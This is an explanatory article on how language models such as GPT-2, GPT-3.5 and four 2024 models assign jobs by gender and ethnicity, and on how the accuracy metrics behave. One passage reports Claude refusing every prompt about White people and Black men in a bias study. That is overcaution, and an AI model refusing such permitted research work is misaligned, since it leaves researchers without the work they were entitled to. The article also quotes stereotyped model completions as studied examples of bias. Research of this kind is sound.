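# Gender and ethnicity in language models' occupational predictions, and why accuracy differs between racial groups

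## What does it mean for a language model to predict the jobs of a group?

An occupational prediction is the job that a language model assigns to a described person, or the kind of person it assigns to a named job. Researchers usually collect these predictions by giving a model an unfinished sentence and recording how it continues. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gives examples on its page for GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2's five continuations of "The Black man worked as a" are "man at a restaurant", "car salesman", "police sergeant", "man-eating monster" and "slave". With "White" in place of "Black", the continuations include a bus conductor, a plumber and a journalist. Hugging Face presents these examples as a warning and says that the bias carries over to all further-trained versions of GPT-2.

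A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of writing, so they reflect that writing's associations between people and jobs. Five continuations are too few to estimate these probabilities well, but over thousands, the share of each job settles near the probability the model gives it.

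In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) drew 7,000 completions from GPT-2 for each combination of gender and ethnicity. With that many completions, a job with a true probability of 10% will nearly always appear in 9.3% to 10.7% of them. In a sample of five, the same job is more likely than not to be missing.

The jobs a model predicts for a group also depend on its sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest tokens. Kirk and colleagues got 250 different jobs from 1,000 completions about "the woman" at the default temperature of 1.0, but only two at 0.1. They kept the default settings for their study because most users do.

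### Two directions of prediction

One way to evaluate a model's job predictions is to measure how often it predicts that a Hispanic woman is a nurse. Another is to measure the share of its predicted nurses who are Hispanic women. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

The first question is what share of the model's predictions for a group goes to each job. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. "Teacher" made up 74% of the jobs it predicted for Black people and 74% of those for Hispanic people. The most common job for White people was software engineer, at 48%, and for Asian people it was dentist, at 46%. These figures don't show what share of the people Llama predicts to be teachers would be Black.

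The second question concerns groups within a job. A researcher can study this by giving a model a job and asking it to describe a worker. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four models write profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, including each worker's gender and ethnicity. Some of the models made nearly every housekeeper Hispanic, while the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 49.8% of maids and housekeeping cleaners were Hispanic in 2025.

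In an invented example of how the two can differ, groups A and B each have 1,000 workers, and a model has made 1,000 predictions for each.

| Job | Real workers, group A | Real workers, group B | Model's predictions, group A | Model's predictions, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 40 | 10 | 160 | 40 |
| Welder | 10 | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| All other jobs | 950 | 950 | 800 | 800 |

For nurses and welders, the model predicts the share of each group within the job exactly right. For example, group A makes up 80% of real nurses (40 out of 50) and 80% of predicted nurses (160 out of 200). But the model is wrong about how common nursing is within group A. It predicts that 16% of the group work as nurses, four times the real figure of 4%.

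Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, links the two directions:

P(group | job) = P(job | group) × P(group) ÷ P(job)

The vertical bar means "given". In words, the share of a job's workers who belong to a group equals the share of that group who do the job, multiplied by the group's share of all workers and divided by the job's share of all workers. In the table, the model's P(nurse | group) is four times the correct value for both groups. Its P(nurse) is therefore also four times the correct value, and the errors cancel. So comparing groups within a job cannot detect that a model predicts the job too often by the same factor for every group. Kirk and colleagues found roughly this pattern in GPT-2, which matched the workforce data fairly closely on group shares within most jobs but assigned far too many people to a few jobs.

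The opposite failure comes from group sizes. Suppose group A really has 4,000 workers and group B 1,000, still with 4% and 1% of them in nursing. A model that reproduces the 4% and the 1% is right about jobs within each group. If a researcher prompts it equally often about both groups and simply counts the nurses, 80% will belong to group A. The true figure is 94%:

(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2) = 0.94

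Kirk and colleagues had this problem because they prompted GPT-2 equally often about every group. They therefore rescaled their counts by each group's share of the workforce before comparing them with real jobs.

Bayes' rule holds for any single set of counts but need not hold between a model's answers to two different prompts. Training does not force the model's completions of "The Hispanic woman works as a" to be consistent with the ethnicities it gives when asked to invent a batch of nurses. The two kinds of prompt therefore provide separate evidence, and converting results from one into the other may be misleading.

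### Groups defined by gender and ethnicity together

The classic argument for studying groups such as Hispanic women or Asian men, rather than studying gender and ethnicity separately, comes from law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) objected to the "single-axis framework", the habit of treating race and sex as separate categories. She argued that this habit makes Black men the standard case of race discrimination and white women the standard case of sex discrimination, and leaves Black women out of both.

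Her first case was *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid people off by seniority. The court would not let them sue as Black women. It found no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, because the company had hired women, all of them white, before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and suggested combining it with another race case against General Motors. An employer could therefore have acceptable numbers of women and of Black workers while employing no Black women.

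The same problem arises in studies of language models, because an average over all women may hide which jobs a model predicts for Black women. A group defined by both gender and ethnicity is called an intersection. Crenshaw also claimed that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". For predicted jobs, this claim can be tested by checking whether combining a gender with an ethnicity changes a prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects. Even if it does not for a given job, the intersection is still worth reporting.

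Another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, shows a practical problem with dividing a population into finer groups: each group contains fewer people. The court let the plaintiff use statistics on Black women alone. Promoting two Black women would have brought their number up to the expected level, and the court would not infer discrimination from so small a gap. Researchers can generate more sentences from a language model, but the benchmark for a small group is still limited by the number of workers in it.

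### The workforce benchmark

Checking whether a prediction is accurate requires real employment figures. Most studies of US jobs take these from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the results in annual tables. The most useful table lists the number of people employed in each of several hundred detailed occupations, and the percentages who are women, White, Black, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino. In 2025, about 163.5 million people were employed in the United States, and 47.1% of them were women. Of the 3.5 million registered nurses, 87.3% were women, 70.6% White, 16.0% Black, 10.6% Asian, and 10.0% Hispanic.

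These percentages give each group's share of the workers in a job. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of a group's workers who hold that job. Hispanic people made up 10.0% of registered nurses and 20.0% of all workers, and registered nurses were 2.2% of all workers, so those Hispanic nurses were about 1.1% of employed Hispanic people (0.10 × 0.022 ÷ 0.20).

The ethnic percentages add up to more than 100 for nurses and to 115.9 for the whole workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Race and Hispanic or Latino Ethnicity*, this is because the survey treats Hispanic ethnicity as separate from race. A Hispanic person can be of any race, and most of the Bureau's tables count that person twice, once as Hispanic and once as White, Black or Asian. In some jobs the overlap is very large. Construction laborers were 86.4% White and 55.2% Hispanic in 2025, so at least 41.6%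 of them were both. A researcher who prompts a model about "the White man" and then about "the Hispanic man" treats the two groups as separate, although they overlap in the benchmark.

The tables also give little data on intersections of sex with race and ethnicity. One table crosses them, but only for broad families of work. In 2025, 29.7% of employed Hispanic women had service jobs, compared with 26.8% of Black women, 19.3% of White women and 17.6% of Asian women. For a detailed occupation such as registered nurse, the published tables give the share who are women and the share who are Hispanic, but not the share who are Hispanic women. For this reason, Van der Linden and colleagues did not compare intersections with the workforce. Kirk and colleagues made the comparison by assuming that the percentage of women is the same in every ethnic group, which affects all their conclusions about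 accuracy for particular intersections.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics prints no percentages in its tables for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, and its 2025 averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. The Bureau also describes new federal standards that will replace the separate questions on Hispanic ethnicity and race with one combined question, and add a Middle Eastern or North African category for people whom the current standards class as White.

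### Measuring the gap

The next table sets real percentages of women from the 2025 CPS beside the predictions of an imaginary model.

| Occupation | Women, real (%) | Women, imaginary model (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 87.3 | 79.3 | −8 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 69.8 | 81.8 | +12 |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 36.2 | 32.2 | −4 |
| Carpenters | 3.1 | 11.1 | +8 |

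A gap in percentage points is one percentage minus another, so the gap for nurses is 79.3 − 87.3 = −8. This is different from a percentage change. The gaps for nurses and carpenters are the same size in points, but the model's predicted share of women is about a tenth lower than the actual share for nurses and more than three times the actual share for carpenters.

A model under-predicts a group in a job when it gives the group a smaller share of that job than the group has in the workforce data, and over-predicts it when the share is larger. The imaginary model under-predicts women among nurses (79.3%, compared with 87.3% in the data) and over-predicts them among carpenters (11.1%, compared with 3.1%). Both terms describe the direction of the difference, without implying motive or harm.

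Mean squared error combines the gaps into one number by squaring each gap, written as a fraction, and averaging the results: (0.08² + 0.12² + 0.04² + 0.08²) ÷ 4 = 0.0072. Lower is better, and zero means a perfect match. Squaring removes the signs, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. It also gives large gaps extra weight, and the 12-point gap for waiting staff accounts for half of the total here.

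Kendall's tau compares rankings and ignores the size of the gaps. It is based on whether the model correctly predicts, for each pair of occupations, which has the higher share of women. Four occupations make six pairs, and the imaginary model gets five right and one wrong, because it puts waiting staff above nurses. Tau is therefore (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

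A high tau alone is weak evidence that a model has the proportions right, because a model can rank the jobs perfectly and still have a large mean squared error. Suppose a second model predicts 53% for nurses, 52% for waiting staff, 51% for janitors and 50% for carpenters. Its tau is 1 because the order is right, but its mean squared error is about 0.098, more than thirteen times the first model's.

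### Accurate about whom, and fair to whom

All of these measures concern populations, not how well a model would guess about a particular person, and improving one can worsen the other. For example, suppose a program has to state the gender of registered nurses and knows nothing else about them. If it always answers "woman", it is right about 87.3% of individuals, but the population it describes has no male nurses. If it answers "woman" at random 87.3% of the time, it reproduces the proportion of women but is right about only 77.8% of individuals.

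Guesses in the other direction, from a person's group to their job, are nearly worthless. Registered nursing employs about 4% of working women, so guessing "registered nurse" for a working woman, knowing nothing else about her, would be wrong about 24 times out of 25. A hiring tool that relied on such an association would misjudge most applicants, even if its overall predictions matched national employment figures.

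Accuracy is also distinct from fairness. The CPS records who holds which jobs, and discrimination is part of how people came to hold them, so van der Linden and colleagues treat its figures as a description, not an ideal. A model that placed no Black women at General Motors in 1963 would have been accurate. Some people would prefer a model that under-predicts women in nursing, even though it is inaccurate, and Kirk and colleagues leave open whether a model should reflect the workforce or correct for its inequalities.

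## Which jobs do models give to women and men of each ethnic group?

The jobs GPT-2 predicts most often for women barely change from one ethnic group to another. The top five include waitress, nurse, maid and teacher whether the prompt mentions an Asian, Black, Hispanic or White woman. For men of all four groups, the top five include security guard, waiter and janitor. Later models predict quite different jobs, and in some of them the predictions depend much more on ethnicity.

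### The GPT-2 experiment

The method comes from *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), in which Sheng, Chang and colleagues gave GPT-2 openings such as "X worked as" and "X had a job as". They replaced X with descriptions of people of different genders, ethnicities and sexualities, and generated 100 completions for each opening and group. Then they scored each completion's sentiment, or how positive or negative it sounded. Sentiment scores can show that a model writes more harshly about one group, but not which jobs it assigns.

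Kirk and colleagues instead counted the jobs in their 7,000 completions per group. Their template was "The [X][Y] works as a ...", where X is Asian, Black, Hispanic or White and Y is man or woman, which gives eight groups and 56,000 completions. Another 14,000 completions, with X left blank, serve as a baseline. The whole study, which also covers religion, sexuality, politics and first names, used 396,000 completions.

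They chose the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because it was the most downloaded text-generation model on Hugging Face in May 2021. Its default settings include a temperature of 1.0 and a "top-k" of 50, so the software draws each token from the 50 most likely. Completions stopped at ten words.

A language-analysis program, Stanford CoreNLP, then picked out the job titles. It found none in 10.6% of the sentences, though some of these did contain a job it failed to recognise, such as "maintenance man". The share of sentences lost this way was roughly even across groups, so the losses probably did not create the differences between groups, but they may hide particular jobs.

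Kirk and colleagues merged close duplicates, such as nurse and nurse practitioner, and counted a sentence with two jobs twice. They kept "waiter" and "waitress" separate, which makes the lists for men and women look more different than they are, since waiting tables is near the top of both.

### The top five jobs for each group

The table below compares the five jobs GPT-2 gives most often to each group with the group's five most common jobs in the United States in 2019. All figures are percentages of the group. The US figures for each gender-ethnicity pair are estimates that assume the same share of women in every ethnic group.

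| Group | GPT-2's top five | Total | US top five (estimated for pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, no ethnicity | waitress 14, nurse 11, maid 6, receptionist 5, teacher 5 | 41 | teacher 4, nurse 4, secretary or assistant 3, cashier 3, manager 3 | 17 |
| Asian women | waitress 14, maid 11, nurse 8, teacher 5, receptionist 4 | 42 | nurse 5, personal appearance worker 4, cashier 3, accountant or auditor 3, manager 3 | 18 |
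| Black women | waitress 18, nurse 10, maid 7, prostitute 5, teacher 4 | 44 | nursing or home health aide 7, cashier 4, nurse 4, personal care aide 3, teacher 3 | 21 |
| Hispanic women | waitress 16, nurse 14, receptionist 7, maid 7, teacher 4 | 48 | maid, housekeeper or cleaner 5, cashier 4, waitress 3, secretary or assistant 3, nursing or home health aide 3 | 18 |
| White women | waitress 17, nurse 11, maid 7, teacher 5, receptionist 4 | 44 | teacher 4, nurse 4, secretary or assistant 4, manager 3, cashier 3 | 18 |
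| Men, no ethnicity | security guard 8, manager 5, waiter 4, janitor 4, mechanic 3 | 24 | manager 4, truck driver 4, construction laborer 2, retail sales supervisor 2, laborer or material mover 2 | 14 |
| Asian men | waiter 9, security guard 7, manager 4, janitor 4, chef 3 | 27 | software developer 11, manager 4, physician or surgeon 2, teacher 2, engineer 2 | 21 |
| Black men | security guard 8, waiter 7, bartender 5, janitor 5, mechanic 4 | 29 | truck driver 6, laborer or material mover 4, janitor 3, manager 3, security guard 2 | 18 |
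| Hispanic men | security guard 9, janitor 7, waiter 7, bartender 5, manager 5 | 33 | construction laborer 6, truck driver 4, grounds maintenance worker 3, carpenter 3, janitor 3 | 19 |
| White men | waiter 6, security guard 6, janitor 5, mechanic 4, bartender 4 | 25 | manager 4, truck driver 4, construction laborer 3, retail sales supervisor 2, laborer or material mover 2 | 15 |

Waitress is GPT-2's most common prediction for every group of women, and the model predicts it far too often. Among real workers, it is a top-five job only for Hispanic women, at 3%. GPT-2's figure for Hispanic women is 18% in the paper's text but 16% in its table, which gives 18% for Black women. Either figure is more than five times the real share. GPT-2 also predicts security guard too often for men. It gives the job to between 6% and 9% of men in every group, but among real workers it is a top-five job only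 for Black men, at 2%.

GPT-2's top-five lists omit some of the most common real jobs. An estimated 11% of employed Asian men are software developers, the largest real share in the table, but GPT-2's top job for Asian men is waiter and its top five include no software job. Cashier is in the US top five for every group of women but in none of GPT-2's. Truck driver is in the US top five for Black, Hispanic and White men but is also missing from GPT-2's lists. GPT-2 can still predict jobs outside its top five, such as software engineer, and over 90% of the software engineers in the baseline completions are men.

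The lists for real workers differ a good deal by ethnicity, even in these rough estimates, but GPT-2's differ much less. Two exceptions are maid, at 11% for Asian women and 7% for each of the other three groups, and prostitute, which is in the top five only for Black women. The workforce tables have no category for prostitute, so there is no benchmark for that result. Kirk and colleagues note that GPT-2 may overestimate it if people commonly use the word as a slur. Further down the lists, GPT-2 associates the word with women of all four ethnicities, but among men only with Black men.

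GPT-2 seems to predict service jobs more often when the prompt mentions any ethnicity. "The man" is a waiter in 4% of completions, "the White man" in 6% and "the Asian man" in 9%. Manager is the second most common prediction for "the man" but isn't in the top five for "the White man", although it is the most common real job for White men. This is probably because writers don't mention everyone's race, so the sentences that do mention it are an unusual sample. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about religion: practising Buddhism is different from being described in a text as "the Buddhist man". GPT-2's predictions for "the White man" may therefore be a poor guide to its predictions for White men whose race isn't mentioned.

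### How concentrated the predictions are

GPT-2 also concentrates women in fewer jobs than men. Eight jobs make up half of the completions for "the woman", compared with sixteen for "the man". Covering 90% of completions takes 43 jobs for women and 66 for men.

Real women's jobs are more concentrated than men's too. Kirk and colleagues cite Glynn's *Explaining the Gender Wage Gap* (2014), according to which 44.4% of women worked in their 20 most common occupations and 34.8% of men in theirs. But GPT-2 exaggerates the concentration. Its top five jobs hold 41% of women, against 17% in the US data, which is 2.4 times too many. For men the figures are 24% and 14%, or 1.7 times. (The paper's text has 10% for real men, but the five jobs in its table add up to 14%.)

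The five jobs predicted most often for Hispanic women make up 48% of their predictions, the highest share among the eight pairs of gender and ethnicity. Among men, the share is highest for Hispanic men, at 33%. Asian men come closest to the real figure, with 27% of predictions in the top five predicted jobs and 21% of workers in the top five actual jobs. However, manager is the only job on both lists, so the similar totals don't show that the predictions are accurate.

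Part of the exaggeration could come from vocabulary, because the US tables divide work into 567 categories while GPT-2 mostly uses everyday words such as "teacher". Kirk and colleagues matched the words to the categories, for example by adding up several kinds of teacher, and report that women's predicted jobs are still too concentrated even after this matching.

They also measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is best known as a measure of income inequality. Sort the *n* jobs from rarest to most common and let *x*ᵢ be the number of times the *i*th job appears. Then:

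G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ ÷ (n × Σxᵢ)

Suppose a model names four jobs 1, 1, 2 and 6 times. The weights in the first bracket are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so G = (−3 − 1 + 2 + 18) ÷ (4 × 10) = 0.4. If all four jobs were equally common, G would be 0. G would approach 1 if there were many jobs and nearly all the predictions were for one of them.

| Prompts | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| No ethnicity | 0.933 | 0.951 |
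| With an ethnicity | 0.939 | 0.956 |

All four values are close to 1 because GPT-2 produces many jobs that it rarely repeats. The gap between women and men is about three times as large as the change from adding an ethnicity. Each value in the second row combines all four ethnic groups. Kirk and colleagues published no separate Gini coefficients for pairs such as Black women or Asian men, so the top-five totals are the best available guide to how concentrated each pair's jobs are.

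The paper's side test of the sampling settings does not fit these results well. With the default settings, 1,000 completions each for "the woman" and "the man" produced more distinct jobs for women (250 against 228), and covering 95% of completions took more jobs for women (97 against 82). The five most common jobs made up 21% of women's completions and 17% of men's. The women's share is still higher, but it is only about half the 41% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why. This weakens the claim that women get a narrower range of jobs.

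### A second model, XLNet

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment on XLNet, the second most downloaded text-generation model at the time. Women's jobs were again more concentrated. Six jobs made up half of the completions for "the woman", and nine made up half for "the man". The top five jobs accounted for 54% for women and 32% for men.

XLNet and GPT-2 predicted partly different jobs. XLNet predicted maid for 27% of women, compared with 6% in GPT-2. Its most common job for men was carpenter, at 11%, followed by mechanic. It also predicted maid for 5% of men, which Kirk and colleagues did not see in GPT-2. They think XLNet's many blank completions made its jobs look more concentrated than GPT-2's.

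The XLNet job lists cover only "the man" and "the woman", so they provide a check on GPT-2's results for gender but not for particular ethnic groups. Adding an ethnicity also affected job concentration much more in XLNet than in GPT-2. XLNet's Gini coefficient for men rose from 0.825 to 0.925, above the 0.899 for women without an ethnicity. In GPT-2, every Gini coefficient for men was lower than every one for women, with or without an ethnicity.

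### GPT-3.5

Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*. Unlike GPT-2, GPT-3.5 had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave in preferred ways. They asked the model to suggest five jobs for a person, and to complete sentences about what the person "worked as", was "likely to work as" or was "well suited to work as". The descriptions covered every combination of race, gender, sexuality and religion, including combinations that left out one or more of these. The genders included trans men and trans women.

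This study does vary race and gender together, but it has very few answers for each combination: 11,964 in total, or about 24 per description. Kotek and colleagues published no shares for the eight pairs. They did print five randomly chosen answers for each:

| Group | Five randomly chosen answers |
|---|---|
| Asian women | software developer; nurse; customer service representative; financial analyst; marketing specialist |
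| Black women | business consultant; physician assistant; doctor; CEO; software engineer |
| Latino women | nurse; restaurant manager; nurse; healthcare interpreter or medical assistant; Spanish teacher or tutor |
| White women | teacher or nurse; nurse; nurse; financial analyst; marketing specialist |
| Asian men | marketing manager; engineer; accountant; engineer; software developer |
| Black men | financial analyst; marketing manager; laborer; software developer; carpenter |
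| Latino men | restaurant cook; warehouse assistant; landscaper; truck driver; construction worker |
| White men | manager or executive; marketing manager; software developer; manager; software engineer |

Five answers per group are too few to establish how often GPT-3.5 gives any job. But the 40 answers include no waitress, maid, security guard or janitor, which would be strange if the model behaved like GPT-2. Most of the jobs are professional or managerial, though all five for Latino men are manual or service jobs. A fuller list for Black women adds entrepreneur, chemist, nurse and social worker, so the high-status jobs in the sample are not due to chance.

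Eighteen annotators also judged whether each answer was biased, with one annotator per answer. They counted an answer as biased if the job corresponded to some part of the person's identity, such as "farm laborer" for a Latino man. They judged 65.8% of answers biased for Latino people, 63.2% for Black people, 53.6% for Asian people, 49.4% for white people and 48.2% when the prompt didn't mention race.

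The most common kind of bias for Black people involved "diversity" jobs, such as diversity consultant or community organizer, which appeared in 40.4% of answers. This figure does not describe answers for Black women or Black men in general, because the large majority of prompts containing "Black" also gave a religion or a sexuality. The printed answers for people such as a "Black gay Muslim man" include many diversity jobs, but none of the ten answers for "Black man" and "Black woman" do. Among Latino people, 14.6% of answers involved translation or other language work, compared with 0.3% for Black people.

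Kotek and colleagues ran a second test that went from jobs to people and looked only at gender. They asked for 2,610 stories about couples, specifying each partner's job. GPT-3.5 made construction workers men about four times as often as women, and cheerleaders women about five times as often as men. The ranking of jobs by gender agreed fairly well with US workforce data (Kendall's tau of 0.66). The ratios are harder to interpret because 95% of the stories paired a man with a woman, so one partner's gender nearly always determined the other's, whatever the other's job.

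### Four models from 2024

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* tests GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.1-70B and Command R+, which come from four companies. The models had to write a 200-word description of a person, including their job, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Some prompts stated the person's group ("a Hispanic man") and others gave only a name ("Juan").

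The results below are GPT-4o-mini's three most common jobs for each group, in percent. The study has no workforce benchmark for them.

| Group | Group stated in the prompt | Name only |
|---|---|---|
| Men | teacher 54, software engineer 24, graphic designer 18 | graphic designer 48, teacher 22, social worker 14 |
| Women | environmental scientist 44, graphic designer 24, social worker 16 | graphic designer 34, social worker 33, teacher 19 |
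| Asian | software engineer 92, graphic designer 4, social worker 2 | social worker 26, teacher 22, community organizer 18 |
| Black | community organizer 64, social worker 22, teacher 10 | community organizer 26, social worker 22, graphic designer 22 |
| Hispanic | community organizer 48, community health worker 20, construction foreman 10 | graphic designer 28, community organizer 20, social worker 20 |
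| White | software engineer 30, marketing manager 28, teacher 26 | social worker 44, community organizer 16, graphic designer 14 |

The study lists jobs by gender and by ethnicity, but not for combinations such as Black women or Asian men. Half of the prompts for each ethnic group were about men and half about women, but the published results combine the men and women in each group.

In one case, the totals are extreme enough to give a minimum for Asian women. GPT-4o-mini predicted software engineer for 46 of 50 Asian people. Only 25 of the 50 were men, so it predicted this job for at least 21 of the 25 Asian women (84%). When the prompt said only that the person was a woman, at most 4% of predictions were software engineer. Stating that a woman was Asian therefore changed most of GPT-4o-mini's predictions. In GPT-2, four of the top five jobs for women came from the same narrow set of service,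 care and office work whether or not the prompt said they were Asian, and the fifth was teacher in both cases.

These shares are much higher than GPT-2's, but the two aren't directly comparable. The study used a lower temperature (0.7, against 1.0 for GPT-2). It also asked for a complete character, so the model may have chosen jobs to fit the rest of the description. For example, GPT-4o-mini made at least 96% of people in every ethnic group politically liberal, which may help explain why it made so many of them community organizers. The samples are also small. With 50 descriptions per group, the 64% for Black people has a margin of error from about 50% to 76%.

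Predictions changed a lot when a name replaced the stated group. For example, the share of Asian people given the job of software engineer fell from 92% to 6%. However, the names may not represent their groups well. The study chose the names most specific to each ethnic group from New York City baby names, and GPT-4o-mini described 80% of the people with "White" names as Jewish. Llama gave 24% of the people with these names the job of rabbi. The results for "White" names probably reflect how the models treat Jewish names more than how they treat White people in general.

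The other models favored different jobs from GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt stated the gender, Claude predicted engineer for every man and 80% of women. Llama's most common prediction was software engineer for men (44%) and teacher for women (54%), while Command R+'s was lawyer for men (30%) and CEO for women (18%). By ethnicity, Command R+ most often predicted lawyer for White, Black and Hispanic people and financial analyst for Asian people. Claude can't be compared by ethnicity because it refused every prompt about White people and Black men, and nearly every one about Asian women.

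### When the prompt includes a work history

All of these prompts give the model little information beyond a person's identity. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five models much more. They took 2,484 résumés and made twelve versions of each, for women and men of six ethnic groups, with the same education, skills and work history. The models then recommended ten jobs for each version. The only consistent difference Keita and colleagues found between women's and men's lists was that men's had slightly more managerial titles.

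In GPT-4o-mini, the top five jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé still typically shared only two or three titles. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. The versions also differed in more than names and pronouns. For example, a résumé might describe a man as a "technical lead" and a woman as a "people manager", so gender alone may not explain even the small difference in managerial jobs.

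## Why did White workers seem to be predicted less accurately than Asian and Black workers?

The main reason is that White workers are the largest group. Kirk and colleagues measured how many percentage points off GPT-2 was when predicting each group's share of each job. White women hold more than a third of US jobs and Asian women about 3%, so there is far more room for error with White women. Other measures rank the groups differently, and on some, GPT-2 does best for White women and worst for Asian women.

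Kirk and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 reproduces the real distribution of occupations by ethnicity with low errors, "especially for Asian and Black workers". They based this on mean squared errors, which compare each group's share of the workers GPT-2 predicted for a job with its share of US workers in that job in 2019. They also published Kendall's tau for the same groups. The table below adds the square root of each mean squared error, a rough guide to the typical gap between the two shares.

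| Group | Share of US workforce, as the paper estimates it (%) | Mean squared error | Typical miss (percentage points) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.1 | 0.0004 | 2.0 | 0.428 |
| Black women | 5.8 | 0.0013 | 3.6 | 0.498 |
| Hispanic women | 8.3 | 0.0049 | 7.0 | 0.521 |
| White women | 36.5 | 0.0182 | 13.5 | 0.664 |
| All women | 47.0 | 0.0238 | 15.4 | 0.628 |

A lower error and a higher tau both indicate more accurate predictions, but the two measures rank the four ethnic groups in exactly opposite orders. The error also rises with group size in every row. It is higher for women as a whole than for any of the four groups of women, which would be odd if it measured only how accurately GPT-2 predicts each group's occupations.

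The four published errors cover only women, although the paper's text refers to Asian and Black "workers". An appendix chart gives the gap between prediction and reality for all eight pairs of gender and ethnicity in each of 32 jobs. Squaring and averaging the women's gaps reproduces the published errors almost exactly. The same calculation for men, which the paper doesn't report, gives 0.0013 for Asian men, 0.0025 for Black men, 0.0108 for Hispanic men and 0.0304 for White men. The order is the same as for women, but each error is larger than the one for women of the same ethnicity.

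A single job can also dominate the average. GPT-2 underpredicts the share of Hispanic women among maids and cleaners by 34 points, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the total squared error for Hispanic women. Without that gap, the error for this group would be about 0.0014, roughly the same as for Black women.

### What Kendall's tau ranks

Kirk and colleagues don't specify which shares they ranked to get tau, but the appendix chart makes it possible to check. Ranking 29 of the 32 jobs (all but bus, taxi and truck drivers) by the share of workers who are White women gives a tau of 0.69 between GPT-2 and the US data. Doing the same for Asian women gives 0.39. Both are close to the published values, so they almost certainly ranked jobs by the share held by women of each ethnic group.

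A tau of 0.664 for White women means GPT-2 puts about 83% of job pairs in the right order. For example, it correctly predicts that White women make up a larger share of nurses than of mechanics. The figure is about 76% for Hispanic women, 75% for Black women and 71% for Asian women, while random ordering would get 50%. The difference between Hispanic and Black women is only about six pairs out of 496, too few to mean much.

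A group's size has no direct effect on tau, because multiplying all of the group's shares by the same number doesn't change their order. But tau still favors White women because their estimated share, which runs from 2% of mechanics to 79% of secretaries, mostly follows the share of women in the job. A model that has learned which jobs women do will therefore rank White women's jobs well even if it has learned nothing about ethnicity.

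For Asian women, the estimated shares range only from near zero to 8%. Many jobs have similar shares, so small errors can reverse their order. Ethnicity also matters more to the ranking. Asian women are an estimated 7.3% of doctors and 4.4% of computer programmers, which puts both jobs near the top of their ranking. GPT-2 predicts 1.9% and 0.2%.

### How rescaling enlarges some errors

To correct for prompting GPT-2 equally often about every group, Kirk and colleagues multiplied each pair's share of a job by the following factor, in which 0.125 is the pair's share of the prompts:

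γ = (gender's share of the workforce × ethnic group's share of the workforce) ÷ 0.125

This is about 2.92 for White women (0.47 × 0.777 ÷ 0.125) and about 0.24 for Asian women (0.47 × 0.065 ÷ 0.125). If GPT-2 named nurses equally often for all eight pairs, each pair would make up 12.5% of its nurses before rescaling. Afterwards White women would be 36.5% and Asian women 3.1%, the same as their shares of the workforce.

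The factor also multiplies the errors. An error of 5 points in the raw counts becomes 1.2 points for Asian women and 14.6 points for White women. Squaring the errors widens the difference, so the same raw error adds about 143 times as much to the White total as to the Asian total.

Secretaries are a real example. Calculated from the published gaps, GPT-2's raw share of Asian women among secretaries was about 3 percentage points above the share needed to match the workforce, and its raw share of White women was about 4 points below. After rescaling, the error is 0.8 points for Asian women and 11 points for White women.

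Dividing each published error by the square of its factor undoes this effect:

| Group | Factor | A raw 5-point error becomes | Published error | Error with the factor undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.244 | 1.2 points | 0.0004 | 0.007 |
| Black women | 0.462 | 2.3 points | 0.0013 | 0.006 |
| Hispanic women | 0.662 | 3.3 points | 0.0049 | 0.011 |
| White women | 2.922 | 14.6 points | 0.0182 | 0.002 |

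White women have the smallest error in the last column, which isn't in the paper. It measures each miss relative to the size of the group, whereas the published errors measure misses as a share of everyone in the job. For judging how far GPT-2's predictions for a whole occupation are from reality, a 10-point error matters more than a 2-point one, whichever group it concerns. But a 2-point error can mean that the model leaves out most of a small group in a job, which matters for judging how well it predicts that group.

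Rescaling is necessary, but Bayes' rule also requires dividing each rescaled share by the total for that job, so that the shares add up to 100%. Kirk and colleagues seem to have skipped this step. Adding their published gaps to the real shares gives some impossible predictions. White men alone would make up about 102% of plumbers, and White men and women together would make up 116% of secretaries and 118% of reporters.

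The eight predicted shares add up to about 144% for secretaries but only 89% for maids. The real shares add up to 111% and 143% respectively, and exceed 100% because the benchmark counts many Hispanic workers twice. Rescaling each job's predicted shares to match the benchmark's total changes the errors only modestly. Over the 29 jobs, the error for White women falls from 0.017 to 0.015, and the error for Asian women rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0006. So the lack of rescaling badly distorts the predictions for some jobs but doesn't explain the large difference between the groups.

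### Comparing GPT-2 with a constant guess

A low error is impressive only if it is lower than a very simple method would achieve. One such method uses only each group's share of the whole workforce. It would predict that Asian women make up 3.1% of nurses, plumbers and every other occupation, and that White women make up 36.5% of each.

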